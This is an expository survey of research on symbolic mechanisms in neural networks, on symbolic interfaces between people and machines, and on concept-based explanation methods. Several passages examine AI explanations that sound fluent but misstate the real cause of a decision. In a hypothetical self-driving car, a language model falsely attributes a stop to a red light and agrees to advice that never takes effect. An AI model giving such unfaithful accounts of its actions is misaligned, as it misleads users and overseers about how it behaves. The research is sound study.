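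Yang and colleagues ran the same patching tests on 12 more open models. All nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families had all three kinds of head and solved the puzzle almost perfectly with ten examples. The four GPT-2 models performed poorly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads. Letter-string and word analogies produced the same three stages, but the heads that mattered for word analogies were often different. The model therefore seems to use the same strategy in several places rather than rely on one general-purpose symbol processor.

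### What makes variables appear

Yang and colleagues suggest that networks acquire abstract reasoning only by developing their own form of symbol processing. A later study by Li and Webb, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), complicates this. They trained small networks from scratch on a similar puzzle with one complete example. Transformers again developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. These transformers kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the activity at the final position and, depending on the rule, rotated that activity so that the correct token reached the output. Li and Webb suspect that training on more varied rules would produce the missing heads, but they haven't tested this.

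Their main measure, the "flip rate", is stricter than the earlier score. They averaged the activity at the example's third token over many ABA puzzles and did the same for ABB puzzles. They then subtracted one average from the activity in a new puzzle and added the other. The flip rate is the share of puzzles for which the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

The flip rate depended on how varied the training data were. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%. In another experiment, Li and Webb reserved some tokens for role A and others for role B during training. When every token had a fixed role, a network could work out the rule by looking up the third token instead of comparing it with the others. These networks still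 solved new puzzles of the same kind almost perfectly, but their flip rate was near zero, compared with 98% for networks whose tokens had no fixed roles. When the tokens swapped roles at test time, networks with a small vocabulary also failed, but those with a large vocabulary did not.

A network can solve an abstract puzzle without variables if the training data contain a shortcut. The networks with the smallest vocabularies did develop variables, but long after they had learned to solve the puzzle.

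The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that seem useful for symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or above. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached 100% in all five runs, although nobody yet knows how it implements the variables. These results undermine the view that networks need special symbolic machinery from the start, at least for puzzles this simple. They also weaken the case made by Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted the architecture to guarantee systematicity. Here, whether the same architecture produces systematicity depends on the data.

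Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, also face a binding problem: to distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, a model has to keep each colour with its shape. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that these models bind features using codes for an object's location that don't depend on what the object is. They traced the models' errors in matching features to failures in these mechanisms. This is evidence that the mechanisms play a causal role, because they explain the models' mistakes as well as their successes.

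Taylor Webb is an author of all three studies, so they are not fully independent of each other. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) provides some separate support. It reports that a model with only two layers can learn an abstract template and complete new sequences that follow it.

### Replacing a network's code with an equation

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) tests whether networks use tensor products without being designed to. The researchers first guess which fillers and roles a network encodes, then fit a tensor product equation to its vectors. The equation includes a step that stretches, rotates and shifts the result, because a network's encoding may not line up with tidy axes. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the equation's.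 If the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured the information needed to produce them.

In small networks that reverse a list of letters, the equation worked almost perfectly when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. It did nearly as well with positions counted from the right, but poorly with positions counted from the left. The method can therefore fail even when the guess about the roles is reasonable. McCoy and colleagues got similar results for copying and interleaving lists, and for four kinds of network.

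They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. Replacing the model's vectors for the input in every layer lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on average in any task. This required roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector had to encode both that token and the earlier ones.

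Edits to individual parts provide better evidence of a causal role. When the input was −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's code for the 3 in its position and added the code for an 8. This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move a word by changing its role. After they did this to "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS behaved as if the sentence had described the economists as polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

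Another experiment addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that "John as lover" and "John as loved" could be unrelated units. McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs while fitting the equation, such as the letter C in third position, and then used it to predict the network's vectors for lists containing those pairs. If the network stored each pair as a separate unit, the equation would have no information about the withheld ones. For a list with three unseen pairs, it could at best assign the three remaining letters to the three remaining positions at random, which would be right one time in six. The equation did clearly better than this kind of baseline for vectors from large language models and from almost every small network, except a transformer that interleaved lists.

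These networks had seen the withheld pairs in their own training, so the experiment doesn't test how they handle new combinations. It does show that most of them build their codes from reusable parts, the property at issue in the systematicity argument. It doesn't explain how the networks produce these codes. The equation also fitted the vectors of GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models in which Yang and colleagues found no robust symbol abstraction heads. A model may therefore store structured information without having the mechanisms to solve abstract puzzles with it.

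### Recombining familiar parts

Older experiments tested recombination through behaviour alone, and the results were discouraging. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), by Lake and Baroni, introduced the best-known test, SCAN, a small artificial language of commands in which "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. Recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time, did almost perfectly when Lake and Baroni split the commands randomly between training and test. In a harder version, the training data included many combinations of other verbs but showed "jump" only by itself. Anyone who understands "run twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but according to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), the networks got only 12.5% of such commands right.

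*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) traces the failure to the network's vector for the new verb, which did not resemble the vectors for known verbs. But the networks also failed when every word was familiar and only the combination was new, as in "jump around right", so the unusual training of a single word does not explain all the failures. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

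Researchers soon found ways to solve parts of SCAN. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) describes a model designed to treat all the verbs as interchangeable, another that used meta-learning and a method that added new training examples. The first model's success is weak evidence of what networks learn on their own, because the interchangeable verbs were built in. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) reports that methods developed for SCAN did not work well on CFQ, a later and more complex benchmark, although pretraining helped. SCAN covers only a small part of English grammar, so *COGS* (2020) questioned whether progress on it would carry over to natural language.

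SCAN is now weak evidence about what networks can do in principle. Its networks were trained from scratch on data where "jump" appeared in only one context, whereas the large language models that Santoro and colleagues assessed could use a newly defined verb. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) used a version of SCAN and found that success depends on how evenly the training data cover the possible cases, as well as on how many cases they include. This fits Li and Webb's finding about varied data.

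But Lake and Baroni's point about efficiency still has some force. A person who learns the made-up adjective "daxy" can immediately use it in any sentence, and they thought the lack of this ability helped explain why networks need so much data. If networks acquire variables only through varied training, they gain the ability late and only after a lot of training. They may also gain it only for the kinds of rule they have practised, as Goodale and Mascarenhas found for one model trained specifically to recombine.

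### Structure without a human name

None of this guarantees that a person can read the structure. In the ABA puzzles, the researchers put in the variables themselves, so they already had names for what they found. McCoy and colleagues likewise have to propose the roles before they can fit an equation. A successful fit shows that their roles cover everything the network encodes, but the roles may also include distinctions the network doesn't make. If the network counted positions only from the left, roles that count from both ends would fit it just as well, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it also counts from the right.

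A label can also pass a good test and still be wrong. McCoy and colleagues examined how seven language models encode a whole sentence at the full stop that ends it. For sentences such as "The photographer called the teacher", the roles subject, verb and object gave a perfect reconstruction. But in every sentence of that form, the subject is also the second word from the left and the fourth from the right. When the grammar varied, roles based on word position fitted much better than grammatical ones. Someone who had tested only the simple sentences could have labelled part of the encoding "subject" when it mainly recorded the word's position. GPT-OSS did use grammatical roles when it had to rewrite sentences, so a label that is right for one task or one part of a model may be wrong for another.

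Word position is a familiar role, but a network could bind its fillers to roles that no linguist or programmer has thought of. A method that tests only proposed roles would miss them. An earlier version of McCoy and colleagues' method learns the roles from the network's activity instead, though someone then has to work out what they mean.

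## Why would machines need symbols to communicate with people?

Researchers can find variables inside a language model by running patching experiments, if they have a good guess about what to look for. But passengers and doctors can't read a network this way. Kambhampati and colleagues would rather have the machine keep a set of symbols that its users already understand and translate between those symbols and its own codes. They call the shared symbols a lingua franca, a language that people use when they have no mother tongue in common.

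### The lingua franca argument

The argument starts from the premise that people want to advise machines and get explanations from them. The hope of advising them is nearly as old as AI research. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, described a program called the Advice Taker that would accept high-level advice from people.

People base their advice to a machine on what they expect it to do, and a good explanation corrects those expectations when they are wrong. Suppose a passenger expects a self-driving car to slow down for cyclists, and it doesn't. The passenger's advice will be about cyclists, and the explanation has to be about them too, even if no unit in the car's network represents a cyclist.

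Kambhampati and colleagues see two ways for people and machines to communicate without shared symbols. One is for people to learn the machine's internal code, which they dismiss as "a rather poor way for us to design our future". They think interaction should be arranged for the benefit of people. The code would also be hard to learn. It took a whole study to trace how language models complete a pattern of three items. Two networks can do the same job with different numbers, so someone who learned to read one might have to start again with the next.

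People and machines can also communicate without symbols, by exchanging raw data that both can perceive, such as images, video and recordings of movement. Kambhampati and colleagues call these "space time signal tubes". A machine can explain a decision with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the decision. A person can give advice by demonstrating a movement or choosing the better of two clips. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that these methods work in some settings, but argue that using them for tasks with a long series of decisions puts too much mental load on people.

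They assert this without measuring it, and their suggestion that the same load led humans to evolve language is a guess. But arithmetic gives the claim some support. Ten yes-or-no facts about a traffic scene can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" covers all of them, whereas a clip shows only one. A learner can generalise from clips, but it can't distinguish two rules that differ only in a rare case until somebody shows it that case. Explanations that highlight part of an image have a similar problem. If the highlighted part contains both a red light and a pedestrian, the passenger can't tell which one made the car stop.

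Silver and Mitchell argue that symbols let agents pass on knowledge with less energy and risk than learning from direct experience. For example, a driver can learn that a road is icy without skidding on it.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that machines should have a symbolic interface in addition to images and demonstrations. They don't claim that machines reason in symbols, so their argument could hold whether or not there is a language of thought.

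Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches nearly the same conclusion with a different argument. Sun argues that explicit reasoning with symbols makes up for what every model of the world leaves out. A traffic light reduces positions, speeds and intentions to one of three colours because a human driver can't track them all. Self-driving cars that shared a detailed model of the junction might not need the light, but pedestrians and traffic engineers still would, because people's memory and attention remain limited however good the machines become.

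Sun's case rests on this thought experiment and a broad reading of the history of computing. The claim that richer models need less explicit symbolic reasoning is also hard to test, because networks trained on more varied data can develop symbol-like variables. The point about pedestrians holds whether or not that claim is true, because it depends only on the limits of human attention.

### Why machine-made symbols do not qualify

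A machine might develop symbols to make its own computation more efficient. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude such symbols from the interface unless they also make sense to people. They cite several methods for learning symbols from the system's own perspective, and warn that these symbols may not be useful to a user.

A car's network might develop a single code for everything that usually makes the car brake within two seconds. The code covers red lights, pedestrians and certain parked vans. It may be an excellent abstraction for controlling the brakes, but no English word covers the same cases. If an engineer labels it "hazard", passengers will wrongly assume that it responds to a patch of ice. Training will not adjust the code to fit the word, because it does not reward the network for being understood.

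Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we could not understand it. Kambhampati and colleagues compare a machine's own symbols to the lion's speech. In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati applied the remark to medicine. Surgical markings on the skin beside harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors do not treat this ink as a sign that a mole is suspicious. If the system had its own symbol for "suspicious", it would mean something different from the doctor's word, and the doctor would have no warning of the difference.

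People can learn a symbol that a machine has coined if something connects it to words they already know. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) proposes having groups of software agents invent words for things that have no name in any human language, then link each new word to the human words whose vectors are closest to it. These links would give a reader a rough idea of what kind of thing the word refers to, but not exactly which things it covers. Kambhampati and colleagues expect that machines with superhuman abilities may have to teach people new concepts before they can explain themselves.

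### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The argument assumes that people can express what they want in symbols. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and he used the term "tacit knowledge" for what we know but can't put into words. For example, people recognise faces but can't say how they do it.

Kambhampati concedes in his column that insisting on explicit knowledge for such tasks was fruitless. Machines became good at them only when they had enough labelled examples to learn from. He complains that researchers now handle every task this way, including those that people designed and can describe. He mentions a study that taught a machine to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out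 by watching colleagues.

Many tasks involve both knowledge that people can state explicitly and knowledge that they can't. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, give the example of a simulated humanoid robot. Its standard reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, combines explicit factors such as speed and the force the robot uses. A robot trained on this formula moves at the right speed but looks unnatural. Most people can recognise a natural walk, but few could write a formula for it.

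Researchers therefore often show people two clips and ask which is better. A common model of these choices, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each clip a total reward *R* and predicts

*P*(A preferred to B) = e^*R*ᴀ / (e^*R*ᴀ + e^*R*ʙ).

If clip A has a total reward of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function until the predictions fit people's choices, and nobody has to say what makes a clip good. The method has helped to train systems for dialogue and text summarisation, so people can give advice through raw data, even on complicated tasks.

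But each choice carries very little information. If a user rejects a clip, that doesn't show whether the steps were too long or the feet landed too hard. Guan and colleagues let users ask directly for smaller steps or softer movements. In tests on four simulated tasks with nine such attributes, about ten rounds of feedback produced the desired behaviour, whereas learning from comparisons took hundreds of choices per task.

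A shared vocabulary saves effort mainly when many people reuse it. Before anyone could ask for softer movements, the system had to learn what "soft" meant from roughly 200 labelled clips, which Guan and colleagues expect developers to provide. If comparisons would take 300 choices per user, named attributes reduce the total for one user only to 210 judgments, made up of 200 labels and ten rounds of feedback. For 20 users, the total is 400 judgments with named attributes and 6,000 with comparisons. The experiment also shows that people can give useful advice in words by naming a direction in which a skill should change, without describing the skill completely.

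In a much larger study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well criteria written in words can predict people's judgments. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. The judgments were real decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a joke. They then trained several models to predict these judgments. Some could use only criteria that a program can check, such as how many software tests a code change fixes. Others could also use criteria written in words, which a language model applied to each text. The most flexible models also learned from the full texts.

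The search for written criteria could have missed some, so the researchers estimated the value of the missing ones from how often the last round of searching found new ones. For example, if a fifth of the proposals in that round were new, and the new ones improved the predictions by 0.4 points, the estimate for all the missing criteria would be 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.1 points. The researchers then added an allowance for rare but valuable criteria.

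Criteria in words or code captured at least 85% of people's shared preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the remainder is tacit knowledge, and they studied only written work, which may be easier to discuss in words than a way of walking. Judging by these figures, a symbolic interface could convey most of what people want in many fields, but rarely all of it.

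They also found that the more a preference model emphasised written criteria, the more it lost of the preferences that the criteria didn't cover. Emphasising the unwritten preferences did not cause a similar loss of the written ones. Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols to supplement other channels, but this suggests that advice in words may partly displace what people convey by example.

### The objection from conversational language models

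In 2021, people usually couldn't discuss a machine's learned representations with it. Today anyone can type advice to a language model in ordinary English and get a fluent explanation in reply. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Mondays with the Machine*, considers this central role for natural language in the interface between people and machines more important than whether the models are intelligent. On this view, nobody needs to build a symbolic interface, because people and machines already share English, which the models learned from their training data.

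In his column, Kambhampati anticipated the objection that human brains are neural networks too, and they developed shared representations and language, so machines that only learn from data might eventually do the same. He answered "Perhaps", but thought machines were far from that point. His forecast has turned out to be wrong about fluent conversation.

Language models also meet one requirement of the argument, that the symbols already have meaning for users. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text. They had seen and handled the things they described and belonged to communities with rules about how to use words. The models therefore avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it. But even if the word "red" is correctly connected to red things in general, that doesn't connect the sentence "I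 stopped because the light was red" to what happened inside a particular car.

Suppose a manufacturer adds a language model to a self-driving car so passengers can talk to it. The driving network has learned to stop behind stationary vehicles but not to respond to traffic lights. This usually works because there is usually a queue at a red light. After one such stop, the language model's explanation, based on the video, is that the car stopped for the red light. The explanation is clear and the light was red, but the car stopped because of the vehicles ahead. A passenger who believes the explanation will wrongly expect the car to stop at a red light on an empty road.

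Advice can fail in the same way. A passenger might ask the car to leave more room for cyclists, and the language model might generate a reply agreeing to do so. If the request never reaches the driving network, the car will pass cyclists as closely as before.

These failures are easy to imagine because the car has separate networks for talking and driving. When one model does both, its words and actions come from the same weights, so a connection between them is possible but not guaranteed. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) points to the early history of chain-of-thought prompting, when users wrote out advice on how to solve a problem and the models appeared to follow it. Later studies questioned whether the models' output matched the advice.

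The lingua franca argument requires words that are tied to the states that drive a system's behaviour, and a system can produce fluent English without that connection. Advice has to change those states as the user intended, and an explanation has to name something that affected the decision.

### How close does the tie have to be?

Saba (2024), in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, argues that neural language models are "utterly unexplainable" because whatever they know about language is buried in millions of weights, none of which means anything on its own. He proposes building language models out of symbols instead. But a network can be explainable even if its individual weights are not. Researchers have found variables spread across a model's activity and changed its answers by editing them. Saba also asks for more than the lingua franca argument of Kambhampati and colleagues,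 which allows a machine's internal workings to remain unreadable.

Sun argues that explanations need not reproduce a system's internal computation, because their purpose is to help people understand, predict and trust what it does. But an explanation can increase trust without improving prediction. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge language model answers they could not check. Seeing the model's written reasoning, or an explanation produced afterwards, made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Whether an explanation helps people predict what a system does is therefore a better test than whether it makes them trust the system. The report about the red light may sound convincing, but it gives the wrong prediction for an empty road.

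The original proposal, by Kambhampati and colleagues, lies between these positions. It would fit a separate symbolic model to samples of the system's behaviour and derive the explanation from that model. Because the explanation is based on behaviour, an engineer can test it without examining the inside of the network. In a simulator, the engineer could change the light from red to green without changing anything else in the scene. If the car still doesn't move, the light was not what held it back. The weakness of this method is that it depends on the samples. If the simulator always puts a queue at the red light, the symbolic model may attribute stops to the light when the queue caused them. An explanation that drew on the network's internal states could avoid this error, but only if someone had identified those states correctly.

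Kambhampati still defends the separation between internal codes and the interface. In their 2025 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the text a model writes before its answer exists to help the model and need not mean anything to users, but the answer must make sense to them. When a model calls an outside tool, such as a calculator or a booking system, the tool must also be able to process the call. They describe such calls as commitments because the effects may be impossible to undo.

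This is largely the same division as in the 2021 proposal, except that the internal code now often looks like English. People readily read a page of a model's working as its thoughts, though they are unlikely to mistake a vector of 300 numbers for an explanation. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the text does not faithfully explain the computation, although it contributes to the answer and can sometimes be read as a series of logical steps.

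Making the internal text readable can also make a model less accurate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero that wrote its intermediate steps in a mix of English and Chinese. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, further training on tidy English text made it less accurate, with no measured improvement in whether the steps were valid. One case doesn't show that readability always reduces accuracy, but it is a reason to keep the interface separate, so that the machine can use whatever code works for it while people get symbols designed for them.

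The position paper also weakens the premise that people need explanations. It recommends that when users must be able to rely on an answer, they or a separate program verify the answer itself. A traveller can check that a timetable has no clashes without knowing how the machine produced it. But someone must first tell a checking program what counts as a clash, and that instruction is a kind of symbolic advice. Many judgments cannot be checked this way. In every field that Spangher and colleagues studied, including mathematics and software, criteria that a program could test captured less of people's preferences than written criteria did.

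The separation between a machine's symbolic interface and its internal reasoning may not last. The 2021 paper speculates that humans evolved a "symbolic persona" to communicate, and that machines might develop one too. Kambhampati and colleagues wonder in a footnote whether the separation would then disappear, since many philosophers believe language has shaped human thought. Language models already use their output in their reasoning to a limited extent, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. But a word can influence the model's next step without having the same meaning in the model as it has for an English reader.

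## How is a symbolic interface attached to a neural network?

Engineers can build a symbolic interface into a network or add one afterwards. To build it in, they train the network to compute values for named concepts and then compute its answer from those values. To add it afterwards, they leave the trained network unchanged and train separate classifiers to detect the concepts in its internal activity. A built-in interface can guarantee that the answer depends on the named values, but it requires labels for the concepts during training. An added one works with any network whose activity engineers can record, but they must check that the network uses what the classifiers detect.

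### Training a network to use named concepts

Researchers call a network with a built-in interface a concept bottleneck model, because all the information on its way to the answer has to pass through a narrow layer of named concepts. Early versions, from around 2009, soon lost out to ordinary networks on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a simple recipe. Engineers choose *k* concepts, resize one layer to *k* units, and penalise each unit during training when its value differs from the label for its concept. The later layers compute the answer from these *k* values alone. If *g* is the part of the network that goes from the input *x* to the concepts, and *f* is the part that goes from the concepts to the answer, the prediction is

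*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The part *g* is a concept extractor, like the one in the self-driving car. The car's engineers write its rules, but this network learns *f* from examples. Its training data include labels for both the concepts and the answers.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on about 36,000 knee X-rays and 12,000 photographs of birds. The X-ray model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists use the same concepts to grade severity. The bird model predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then chose one of 200 species.

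A user can correct a concept and see the answer change. Suppose, to simplify, that *f* has learned the formula

grade = 0.4 × narrowing + 0.6 × bone spurs.

For one X-ray, the model gives narrowing a value of 1 and bone spurs a value of 2, so the grade is 1.6. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.4. She could also make this change just to see how much the grade depended on the spur.

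Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the true labels. Correcting only two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well doctors would choose which concepts to correct. The bird results are even more optimistic, because the simulation assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

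In these tests, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. On X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time, and the ordinary network 17.5%.

How well corrections work depends on how the model is trained. When Koh and colleagues trained *f* on the true concept labels, the model gained the most from having all its concepts corrected, because *f* had learned to use values like the corrected ones. It did slightly worse without corrections, because *f* then had to work with the imperfect output of *g*. They also trained both parts together, varying the weight given to the concept labels. When that weight was very low, replacing the concept values with the true ones made the X-ray grades slightly worse, because the values no longer matched the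 concepts they were named after and *f* had adapted to the mismatch.

In a strict bottleneck, the input can affect the answer only through the concept values. If changing the value called "bone spurs" changes the grade, the model's grade depended on that value. This makes the explanation faithful to the last part of the computation, but doesn't guarantee that the value tracks bone spurs. High accuracy on new images is evidence that it does, although Koh and colleagues warn that the new images may contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input the concept values responded to, and found that the values did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A value can also carry hidden information about other things, a problem known as concept leakage.

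Training on concepts can still make a network less dependent on incidental cues, such as the background of a photo. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the best bottleneck models got 48% wrong. Attributes such as black wings occur in many species, so they appeared against many backgrounds during training, which made the background less useful for predicting them.

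### Reading concepts from a finished network

Many networks already exist without a bottleneck, and retraining them may be expensive. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for them called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. An analyst who wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras would proceed as follows:

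1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. For some concepts, 30 examples were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activity moved slightly in that direction.

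The last step uses a directional derivative. If *a*(*x*) is the layer's activity for photograph *x*, and *h* is the part of the network that turns this activity into a zebra score, then

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*.

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the zebra score rises as each unit's activation increases. Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 80 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

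Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5. For two widely used image networks, the concepts that passed this test included stripes for zebras, red for fire engines, and "female" for aprons, a link nobody had deliberately trained the networks to make.

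Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They printed captions on pictures of cabs and cucumbers, trained several networks with captions of varying reliability, and then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps instead correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

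A directional derivative is better evidence than decoding alone, because it measures an effect on the output. But the direction may represent something that only appears alongside the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked first, presumably because of the suits in the example photographs. The TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of each effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

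The method also does not guarantee that the network represents the concept at all. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on an ordinary X-ray network, the classifiers predicted the concepts less accurately than a bottleneck did, with a typical error of 0.68 compared with 0.53.

Even an accurate classifier may detect information that barely affects the network's output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom were in danger. A linear classifier trained on the model's activity ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time, but the model flagged only 65 of the 144 in its replies. If a hospital had reported the classifier's output as the reason for the model's advice, the report would often have contradicted the advice.

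A classifier also doesn't provide a way to correct the network. In another test by Kim and colleagues, a network often graded mild cases of a diabetic eye disease as moderate. TCAV showed that its mild grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease. The doctor who reviewed this wanted to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight. Koh and colleagues point out that knowing a concept's direction doesn't show how to change that concept without changing others.

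### Explaining why the machine rejected a plan

Koh's and Kim's methods explain judgments about single images. But people who work with a machine that plans ahead often have a different plan in mind and want to know why the machine didn't choose it. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this exchange using three models: the person's own model, which covers their abilities, preferences and goals; the machine's model, which it uses to make decisions; and the person's model of the machine, which contains the expectations that an explanation should correct.

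A video game player might expect a character to walk straight to a key it has to reach. In the machine's model, that path is fatal because there is a skull on it. An explanation needs to add the skull to the player's understanding of the game, in words the player uses.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system that finds such facts. It relies on a list of concepts from the user and a trained classifier for each. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the machine plans to jump over the skull, and the user asks why it doesn't just move left. The system then searches for a precondition, which is a condition that must hold for an action to work:

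1. It runs the user's plan in its own simulator and finds the action that fails.
2. It lists every concept that is absent at that moment, such as "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". Each is a possible missing precondition.
3. It takes random walks from states in the two plans and tries the same action in the states it reaches. If moving left works when the character is not on a ladder, being on a ladder can't be a precondition, so the system crosses it off.
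4. It reports a concept that remains. Here, moving left failed because "no skull on the left" was false.

If the system rules out every concept, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete, meaning that the user has not supplied a concept that could explain the failure.

A plan may also work but cost too much. The researchers added an attack action to the game, and the user can ask why the machine doesn't attack the skull. The system looks for the smallest set of concepts that guarantees a high enough cost. Here, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the machine's whole plan costs 20. If the full list of concepts can't account for the difference, the system again reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

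A concept can survive the search for a precondition just because it is nearly always present. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each explanation. Let *p* be the share of all states in which a concept is present, and let *q* be the current probability that it is not a precondition. If the system sees the action work in a state where the concept is present, the new probability is

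*q*′ = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *q*).

If *q* starts at 0.5 and a concept is present in half of all states, *q* falls to *q*′ = 0.33, so the probability that the concept is a precondition rises to 67%. For a concept present in 95% of states, it rises only to 51%. The full calculation also allows for mistakes by the classifiers. The system drops a concept when this probability falls below 1%, rather than after one contrary observation.

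Sreedharan and colleagues also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, pushing carried a high penalty until the player turned on a switch. In another, the penalty applied to pushes from certain cells. The system found the intended explanation in every test.

| Test | Concepts, before adding the opposite of each | Average classifier accuracy | Confidence in the explanation |
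|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, missing precondition | 10 per screen, chosen by the researchers | 99.72% | About 0.50 for three questions on one screen, 0.86 for a question on another |
| Sokoban with a switch, cost | 18, from a survey of graduate students | 99.46% | 0.9996 |
| Sokoban with costly cells, cost | 32, from a survey of graduate students | 99.34% | 0.998 |

The confidence of about 0.50 is low because those three preconditions were common concepts. The system still ranked them highest because it had eliminated every alternative.

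These tests are weaker evidence of how well the system detects an incomplete vocabulary, because the vocabulary always included a suitable concept. Some of the less accurate classifiers caused false alarms by missing concepts that were present, which led the simple search to rule out the right precondition and end with no candidates. The researchers switched to probabilities for this reason.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If the user has supplied no concept for the switch, the system may keep an irrelevant one, such as "left of the box", because it was true in every sampled state where pushing worked. The system then gives a wrong explanation instead of reporting that a concept is missing. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar risk when a machine interprets a person's demonstration using a fixed list of concepts, and suggest that the machine always keep some uncertainty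 about its interpretation. When it detects that a concept is missing, they suggest that it highlight the relevant part of the image and ask the person for the concept. If the person has no word for it, they may have to coin one.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on graduate students. Of 20 participants, 19 preferred the explanation with the precondition to one that only pointed out the action that failed. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts to a list of each step's cost. Participants were less sure that the explanations were complete, with average ratings of 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

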